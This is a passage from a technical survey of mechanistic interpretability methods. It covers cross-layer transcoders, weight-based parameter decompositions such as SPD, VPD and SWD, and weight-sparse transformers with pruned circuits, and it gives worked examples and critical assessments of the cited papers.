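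The graphs also omit inactive latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what turned those latents off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", but researchers would have to suspect the mechanism in advance to make that comparison.

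Each graph covers a single prompt. The weights between latents are fixed, so they should describe connections that hold for all prompts. But millions of latents share the residual stream, and many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often both latents are active removes much of this interference. It also hides inhibition, since a latent that reliably turns another off is never active at the same time as it. Splitting also makes it hard to compare graphs from different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve.

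Finally, the CLT may reach the right outputs by a different method from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap widened considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

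### Replications, attention and unfaithful replacements

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a separate library, reproduced the approach on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer on the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a budget of active latents instead of giving each layer the same number. With 360 active latents per token, this raised the replacement score by only 0.04 and completeness by only 0.008.

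The natural way to explain attention is to attribute each head's attention score to pairs of latents, one at the position the head reads from and one at the position it writes to. If each position has a hundred active latents, there are 10,000 pairs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained sparse substitutes for attention layers as well as transcoders for the MLPs, and obtained a clear graph of induction, which the frozen-attention graphs miss. However, the model had only two layers and was too small to show much else. The work on Claude Haiku 3.5's rhyming head described earlier used the same kind of pairs in a much larger model.

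Other researchers have tested whether the replacements work outside language. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when CLTs replaced only its late MLPs, but got worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs that it studied in an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, without error corrections. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges.

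*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with reduced MLPs that kept only the most active neurons, with or without a simple learned correction. The transcoders changed the model's output probabilities substantially more than any of the reduced MLPs did. Yet they explained about as much of the variance in the MLP outputs as some of the corrected versions, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would have missed the difference. The paper also concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

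Ameisen and colleagues had instead found that both kinds of transcoder were clearly better than neurons on reconstruction and interpretability. The two comparisons used different models, measures and ways of selecting neurons, so they don't show which units are better in general. But a graph built from neurons takes little extra work, so it makes sense to try one before training a CLT.

A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the first, so there will always be some doubt about whether the two compute in the same way. Some researchers instead try to split the original network's weights.

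## Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one of a different kind, so it can compute things that the original layer can't. Even when its outputs match the original layer's, someone who wants to change the model still has to work out which original weights to edit. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights and writes them as a sum of pieces. Any selection of those pieces adds up to a possible set of weights for the same architecture, and the method works the same way on attention layers and MLPs.

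In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from toy networks to an entire small language model. The idea depends on a network using only some of its weights on each input. For example, a neuron's output weights have no effect while its ReLU is off. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this modularity, since without it there would be no separate parts to find.

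### Rank-one pieces

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix $u v^{\top}$, which reads one direction $v$ and writes along one direction $u$. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$, the input (3, 5) has a dot product of 3 with $v$, so the piece writes (0, 6). The input (0, 5) has a dot product of zero, so we could delete the piece on that input without changing the output.

The decomposition writes each weight matrix as

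$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

This resembles the singular value decomposition described earlier, but the pieces don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A matrix that computes with features in superposition may need that many.

### Four requirements

There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. To narrow them down, Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four things:

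- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Few pieces matter on any one input.
- On that input, we can remove the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, and get the same output.
- Each piece is simple.

Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network could count as a single piece. The third requirement rules out a lookup table. For every training text, we could invent a piece that gives the right output on that text and declare it unimportant on all others. Keeping only the important piece for each text would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly but explain nothing. This fails if we may leave in any of the unimportant pieces, because they then interfere with the important one.

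The words "in any combination" also settle what to do with pieces that cancel. Suppose that on some input, piece A adds 3 to the score of a token and piece B subtracts 3:

| Pieces left in | Effect on the score | Change from the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | +3 − 3 = 0 | None |
| Neither | 0 | None |
| A only | +3 | +3 |
| B only | −3 | −3 |
| A and half of B | +3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | +1.5 |

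If a test removes A and B together, the score doesn't change and both count as unimportant. But removing either alone changes the score, so under the stricter rule both count as important. If a researcher later groups A and B into one larger component, that component does nothing on this input and counts as unimportant. Importance therefore depends on where the boundaries between components are drawn, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing rank-one pieces before grouping them may make their test stricter than necessary.

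The rule also handles the backup pair from the earlier interaction table. It requires at least one of the two to count as important but doesn't determine which.

The strict rule should also let researchers combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of a whole behaviour. If ten pieces account for one prompt and twelve for another, a network containing both sets should still handle both prompts.

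### From attribution to adversaries

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in the January 2025 paper that contained the compressed-computation network described earlier. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered most on each input, kept the top $k$, and trained them to reproduce the network's output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) listed three faults in APD. Every component was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components needed 1,000 times the memory. APD also found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, whose right value nobody knows in advance for a real model. Finally, APD relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when we remove part of the network.

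Their replacement, SPD, uses rank-one pieces, which are far smaller. A full matrix connecting 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one piece of it takes 3,840 numbers. SPD also uses random removal instead of gradients. It recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test APD and in two harder ones. One of these toy networks was the compressed-computation model, which is a poor example of computation in superposition, so success on it is weaker evidence for SPD than it seemed.

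SPD had problems on language models because random removal rarely finds the worst case. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant pieces affect a score, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. Shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes exactly the 50 negative pieces changes it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could find removals that made the model's outputs worse than random outputs.

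Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful removals during training. But this can be too strict, because the contributions of 0.1 might be harmless interference from features in superposition, which normally cancels and which we would not want in an explanation.

As a compromise, the adversary in their tests must use the same removal settings at every position in a batch of 128 texts. It can then exploit faults that affect many inputs but can't tune itself to the noise in a single input. Training has to use less compute, so it carries a set of adversarial settings over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step.

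### Causal importance and masks

VPD gives each piece a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. Zero means that we should be able to remove any amount of the piece there, and 1 means that we must leave it intact. The piece is then multiplied by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

where $r$ is either random or chosen by the adversary. With $g = 0.2$, the mask is 0.2 when $r = 0$, 0.6 when $r = 0.5$ and 1 when $r = 1$. The masked pieces add up to a new weight matrix, and the model should give nearly the same output with it as with the original.

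Measuring $g$ directly would take far too many experiments, so a separate transformer learns to predict it from the model's activations. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, this predictor has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model they decomposed. It was trained on about a quarter as many tokens. If training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the model.

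A predictor this large could also choose pieces that happen to produce the right answer, even if the model doesn't use them that way. Bushnaq and colleagues say almost perfect reconstruction is trivial if they train with the importance values themselves as masks. Random and adversarial masks make it harder to choose pieces this way because the predictor can force a piece to be kept but not removed.

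### The five loss terms

VPD trains the pieces and the predictor together, with a loss made up of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when the adversary chooses $r$ | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output when $r$ is random | 0.5 |
| Importance | High importance values | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
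| Remainder | The difference between the summed pieces and the original weights | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients differ so much because the terms have very different scales. By the end of training, the mean squared error in the weights was 0.0000024, but multiplied by its coefficient of ten million, it contributed 24 of the total loss of 24.6. VPD treats the remainder as one more piece of each matrix, always with zero importance, so that the pieces add up exactly to the original matrix.

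The importance term sums $g^p$ over all the pieces. Training starts with $p = 2$, which is easier to optimise, and ends with $p = 0.4$. A piece with an importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to this sum at first and 0.76 at the end, so the penalty for keeping many pieces at half importance grows.

The frequency term is there because rank one doesn't guarantee simplicity. If two unrelated mechanisms write along the same direction $u$, their sum is still rank one:

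$$u v_A^{\top} + u v_B^{\top} = u\,(v_A + v_B)^{\top}.$$

Suppose two pieces each matter at 100 positions in a batch, and never at the same one. The importance term is 200 whether VPD merges them or keeps them separate. The frequency term multiplies each piece's count $n$ by $\log_2(1+n)$, which gives 200 × 7.65 = 1,530 for the merged piece and 2 × 100 × 6.66 = 1,332 for separate ones, so keeping them separate gives a lower penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and say that the field still has no principled measure of how simple a piece is.

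### A four-layer language model

The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large text collection, then used VPD to decompose all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 pieces allowed, 9,972 were used. An average of 205 mattered at each position, or about nine per matrix, whereas each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

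The table below shows how well the model works with pieces removed. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss as the reduced model.

| Pieces left in | Loss | Training compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
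| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Every piece with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do better than keeping only the important pieces because they leave part of the others in, so the pieces that VPD calls unimportant still contribute something together. The 8 to 27% recovered under masking compares well with the roughly 10% recovered by the sparse autoencoder for a single layer of GPT-4, since the masks here cover every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute, which would distort the comparison.

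VPD was compared with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once and measuring how much the loss rose. VPD did better than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active units. But VPD had been trained to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, which favoured VPD on this test.

They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. Some always received clean inputs from the original model, others received inputs that included the errors of earlier replacements, and others trained with one layer replaced at a time. Here are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

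| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD, keeping pieces with importance above 0 | 0.32–0.42 across all three tests | |

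VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are evaluated the way they were trained, but only VPD works about equally well on all three tests. Transcoders trained together seem to learn to correct one another's errors, which lowers the loss without making any of them a better copy of its MLP. In this comparison, VPD's consistency across tests is better evidence for it than its earlier lead in sparsity.

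### Splitting, labels and repeated runs

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits its pieces, as larger dictionaries split their latents, by training it with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces. The number of pieces in use, the sparsity and the reconstruction hardly changed. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split pieces merely because more are available.

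They also found that 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder each closely matched several in a larger one, compared with only 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD decomposition. VPD pieces from different runs don't match well in general, so the 2.7% is less reassuring than it looks.

Between runs with different random seeds, a piece's best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the write direction, 0.52 for the read direction and 0.28 for the whole rank-one piece. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, but those trained on the final output scored 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a piece can be useful without belonging to a uniquely correct set of mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty.

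VPD's pieces are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. In the test, a language model saw several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, and better than those trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### Attention pieces that span heads

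A weight piece can include weights from several attention heads, because the matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix. If $c$ runs over query pieces and $c'$ over key pieces, the attention score in head $h$ is, leaving out scaling and the effect of distance,

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c^{h} \cdot u_{c'}^{h})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j),$$

where $u_c^h$ is the part of the write direction that belongs to head $h$. The heads share the same pieces but can combine them with different strengths. The model's second attention layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, so each score splits into 720 terms.

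In that layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that were important on nearly every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is important on punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention back to the last boundary in the text. Different heads do this over different distances.

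Another query piece activates strongly on most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", when a matching key piece is present. On "she is", it is active but makes little difference. The pair that detects "it is" also sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These findings show that one piece can affect several heads, so a head-by-head analysis would describe the same piece several times. Luger and colleagues lacked an example of a behaviour that we can understand only by looking at several heads together. These findings don't quite provide one, because each head's attention to recent tokens makes sense on its own. Weak evidence suggests that the heads copy different information from those tokens, which would let the layer carry more information than a single head could.

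### A six-piece circuit that fails

On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction with and without an adversary:

| Search method | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with importance values as masks | With adversarial masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
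| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and predict a pronoun. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which suggests that they leave out pieces that support other words. The prediction fails when an adversary may choose which other pieces to leave in.

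Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many small circuits in the literature may be unfaithful for the same reason. That seems plausible wherever researchers searched for a mask and then tested only that mask. However, the adversary creates mixtures of pieces that the intact model never uses, so the six pieces can still matter even though they fail its test. They are enough to produce the answer under one kind of removal, but they leave out much of what affects it.

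### Editing one piece

If a piece has one function, changing its weights should change that function and little else. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece in the third layer's MLP that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

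The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. The paper compares it with trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix. Compared with the manual edit, an adapter trained on 10 examples did less damage to text around emoticons but more to text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples did less damage than the edit to both.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose an easy case, because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons. The manual edit needed no examples of the new behaviour, which could be useful where examples are hard to get. But the decomposition had already used billions of tokens of ordinary text, so the edit took little work only for someone who already had the pieces.

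### How far the decomposition falls short

The most serious weakness concerns the requirement that sets VPD apart. With more steps of adversarial search, the model's output moved further and further from the original, as measured by KL divergence:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so after 160 steps the output has little in common with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because of the harmless interference discussed earlier. That doesn't fully explain these figures, because the test already makes the adversary use the same settings across 128 texts. The adversary may still be fitting that particular batch, since it can adjust about 39,000 settings on 65,536 token positions. Trying the harmful settings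 on new texts would show how general the fault is.

Nobody knows how robust a decomposition must be for explanations of single prompts to combine. Bushnaq and colleagues propose, as a practical standard, that it withstand the removals people are likely to make. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology needs the rest of the model to keep working after that deletion, but not after every possible one.

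Some pieces still have two functions. In some VPD decompositions, a piece did one thing when the activation along its read direction was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. The sign of the activation can distinguish the two functions, but a label that ignores the sign will mix them. One of the six pieces in the "princess" circuit seems to respond both to words about women and to scientific text.

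The paper lists several other limitations. The predictor treats importance as nearly all-or-nothing, although real effects vary continuously. The grouping method links only pieces that matter at the same position, so it could miss the connection between the query and key of an induction head. The graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt but not the function that connects them, so a graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

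The model is also very small. Applying VPD to another model usually requires retuning six settings, three of them extensively, and a larger model will probably need a larger predictor.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues tested VPD in August 2026 in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, which proposes an alternative that needs less compute. They replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 models. With its original loss, VPD didn't match the original model closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they had to train it to reproduce the matrix's output instead. This suggests that VPD may not transfer easily to other models, though its developers designed it for whole models, and a competing group may not have found the best settings.

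Their own method, SWD, approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B.$$

Here $h$ is a typical input to the matrix, written as a row. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, again a rank-one piece. VPD limits how many pieces matter on each input, whereas SWD limits how many numbers each piece reads and writes. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, a VPD piece can have 3,840 connections, while an SWD unit that reads 20 dimensions and writes to 30 neurons has 50.

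The algorithm alternates between improving $A$ with $B$ fixed and improving $B$ with $A$ fixed. It needs no importance predictor, and a variant that treats all input directions equally needs no data. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the small errors built up, so they also had to fine-tune the nonzero entries on text.

For single matrices, they report that SWD matched the accuracy of transcoders and other strong baselines with less than 1% of the data. They then built circuits for tasks such as choosing between two names, and compared only replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. SWD's circuits reproduced a behaviour with fewer connections, and removing fewer connections was enough to disrupt it. They also ran the single-matrix test on Qwen3.5-27B, a model about 400 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

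The saving in data is a clear practical advantage, but counting connections favours SWD, because SWD minimises that number. The number of connections is also a doubtful measure of simplicity for units that read from the residual stream. We could rotate that space without changing the model's behaviour, and a unit that reads 20 coordinates before the rotation might read all 768 after it.

SWD also drops the requirement that we can remove unimportant pieces in any combination. Yan and colleagues test a circuit by replacing the units either outside or inside it with their average values, which is closer to the older circuit tests than to VPD's adversary. SWD is therefore easier to try on a single matrix of a large model, while VPD's claim is stronger but not yet fully supported. Yan and colleagues took the idea of sparse connections from models trained from the start with mostly zero weights.

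## Training networks that come apart more easily

Every method described so far takes a trained network and tries to divide it into parts. The alternative is to change the architecture or the training so that the network's own neurons and weights are easier to interpret. Researchers then don't need to learn a separate dictionary or a decomposition of the weights and show that it matches the network. But they can only study networks trained this way, which may be less capable than the ones people use or may work differently.

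### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP. Ordinary functions such as the ReLU act on each neuron separately, while theirs, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_k = x_k \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)_k.$$

A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This pushes training toward putting features on single neurons.

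Using SoLU alone made a model perform only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU restored the lost performance. But normalisation rescales the whole vector, so a spread-out pattern that SoLU has shrunk can be scaled back up. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that superposition remained in the small activations, where someone inspecting the neurons could easily miss it.

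They also tested whether the neurons had become easier to interpret. Evaluators spent a minute or two reading the text that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this measure, because the text that most strongly activates a neuron may not show its other meanings.

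### Holding most weights at zero

In their 2025 work on sparse circuits, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix, by absolute value, to zero. If they kept half the entries, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

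Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many coordinates. The coordinates also become more meaningful, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

A post about the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds that weights of zero guarantee there are no "interference weights". These are the large but meaningless connections that made it hard to interpret a cross-layer transcoder's weights without a particular prompt.

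### Pruning the model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch that applied to all prompts and positions. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation over the training text. A node could be a neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge was a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

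They then trained the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes. An on/off switch gives no useful gradient, because a tiny adjustment usually doesn't flip it, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They normally looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

They compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model, with nearly all its weights nonzero) that had about the same loss on the training text. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When they removed only the circuit from the sparse model, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuit's nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

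### How a sparse model closes a string

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer reads the opening quotation mark. One neuron, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of mark. Another, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
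2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without any examples of the task.

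They also tested whether the query is constant by fixing it on all training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase from removing the head's output, so the description is close but not exact. Some of the nodes also have other meanings outside this task.

A second circuit allowed them to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list should end in "]" or "]]", one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

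| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Model's ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] (right) |
| Nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (right) |
| Long nested | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |

The full sparse model failed on long nested lists. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made it predict "]]". These are good tests because the researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit before finding them in the full model.

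This circuit would have been much harder to find without examples, because its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. In circuits for more complex tasks, many nodes are still polysemantic, though less so than in dense models.

### The cost in compute and capability

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the other units perform about 60 trillion. Sparse models mostly can't use the faster units because their nonzero weights are scattered.

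Making a model sparser without changing its total size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, but they hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models.

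### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tested the pruning method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, as in the original work. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, where the correct word is "she" or "he".

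In the circuit for the sensible version, the pruned head attended to every token equally, whereas the original head had attended strongly to the name. The pruned head still worked because the value nodes that pruning had kept were active almost only on names.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name's gender, but pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name works just as well. The two rules give opposite answers on sentences where both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of these, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone, but many of the pruned circuits were wrong on almost all of them.

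Gao and colleagues' removal test might not catch this. It shows that the nodes matter to the full model, but they might do something different there than in the circuit. The replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. Its results count against the pruning method, not against sparse training itself. They also suggest that predictions about the unpruned model, like those about long lists, are better evidence than a small circuit with a low loss.

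### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a simple role across all of a model's text, rather than starting from a task as pruning does. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which wrote short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers kept the best of up to 100 rules for each weight.

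Two checks determine a rule's score. Let $L_0$ be the normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ the loss when the weight is present only where the rule holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where the rule doesn't hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}.$$

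Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0100. Restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.0010, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.0085, so the inverse is 15%. A rule passes if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%, so this one passes. A rule that is always true would pass too, so the researchers also require a rule to hold at no more than half of all positions.

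They sampled nonzero weights from OpenAI's sparse model, from a sparse and a dense model produced for the replication described above, and from Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The strictest test tried each rule on ten new sets of text and required a reliably high average score:

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass the strictest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
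| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense story model is the more useful control because it was trained on the same stories as its sparse counterpart. The sparse model's share is about 8 percentage points higher than the dense model's on all three tests, but the ratio between them rises from 1.6 on the original text to about 6 on the strictest test. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. The paper's abstract gives a share of 12 to 31%, but the sparse models' results on the strictest test are 15.0% and 9.6%. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

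Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because if 99% of a model's weights are zero, 99% would count as explained even if nobody understood the rest.

The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Most only check for particular tokens. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. This is more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but we would still need the neuron's output weights to know how the model uses this information.

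### Python concepts in OpenAI's sparse model

A sparse model trained on code might recognise a construct such as a loop, or only the word "for". Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, tried to distinguish these cases in the sparse model that OpenAI released. The study covers 106 concepts (43 kinds of syntax and 63 built-in objects such as "print" and "list"). Wilam ran 63,800 short programs through the model and recorded which coordinates each MLP layer wrote to at the last token. A concept's "circuit" is the set of coordinates that were consistently active, whatever the concept was combined with. It doesn't include the connections between those coordinates.

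For concepts with their own keyword, other programs contained the keyword without the construct, such as "break" inside a comment. A coordinate counts as specific to the concept if it was active for the construct but not for the keyword alone.

The headline result is that up to 62.5% of the most active units were specific to the concept. That is 10 of 16 units, at one layer and one setting, for six simple statements such as "break" and "import". The count was 32 of 55 for 18 other kinds of syntax with keywords, and 0 of 36 for built-in objects. Broader averages at the same setting were only 9.8% for syntax and 0.3% for built-in objects.

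This suggests that the model represents some syntax as more than a keyword. But Wilam didn't remove any of these units, so we don't know whether the model uses them. Some might respond to other differences between the two sets of programs, such as whether the last token is inside a comment. The paper also describes its 1,276 pairings of syntax and objects as all the possible ones, but 43 × 63 is 2,709, so either the count or the claim of full coverage is wrong.

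### Bridges to a dense model

The main objection to this work is that a dense model may not compute the same way as a sparse one. The sparse models were trained under a constraint designed to prevent the overlap that makes dense models hard to understand. A dense model might never use the readable method that a sparse model uses to close strings.

Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models are alike. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists. They also found that sparse and dense models tend to do well and badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random weights. Both results concern behaviour, though, and models with different mechanisms can make the same mistakes.

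To connect the mechanisms directly, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. If $h_i^{d}$ and $h_i^{s}$ are the dense and sparse residual streams at point $i$, each bridge has an encoder $f_i$ and a decoder $g_i$, trained so that

$$f_i(h_i^{d}) \approx h_i^{s}, \qquad g_i(h_i^{s}) \approx h_i^{d}.$$

A bridge therefore works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. Training also includes mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. The output of a mixed run should match the dense model's. Two four-layer models have eight such layers each and could be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways, but training uses only the mixed runs that switch models once.

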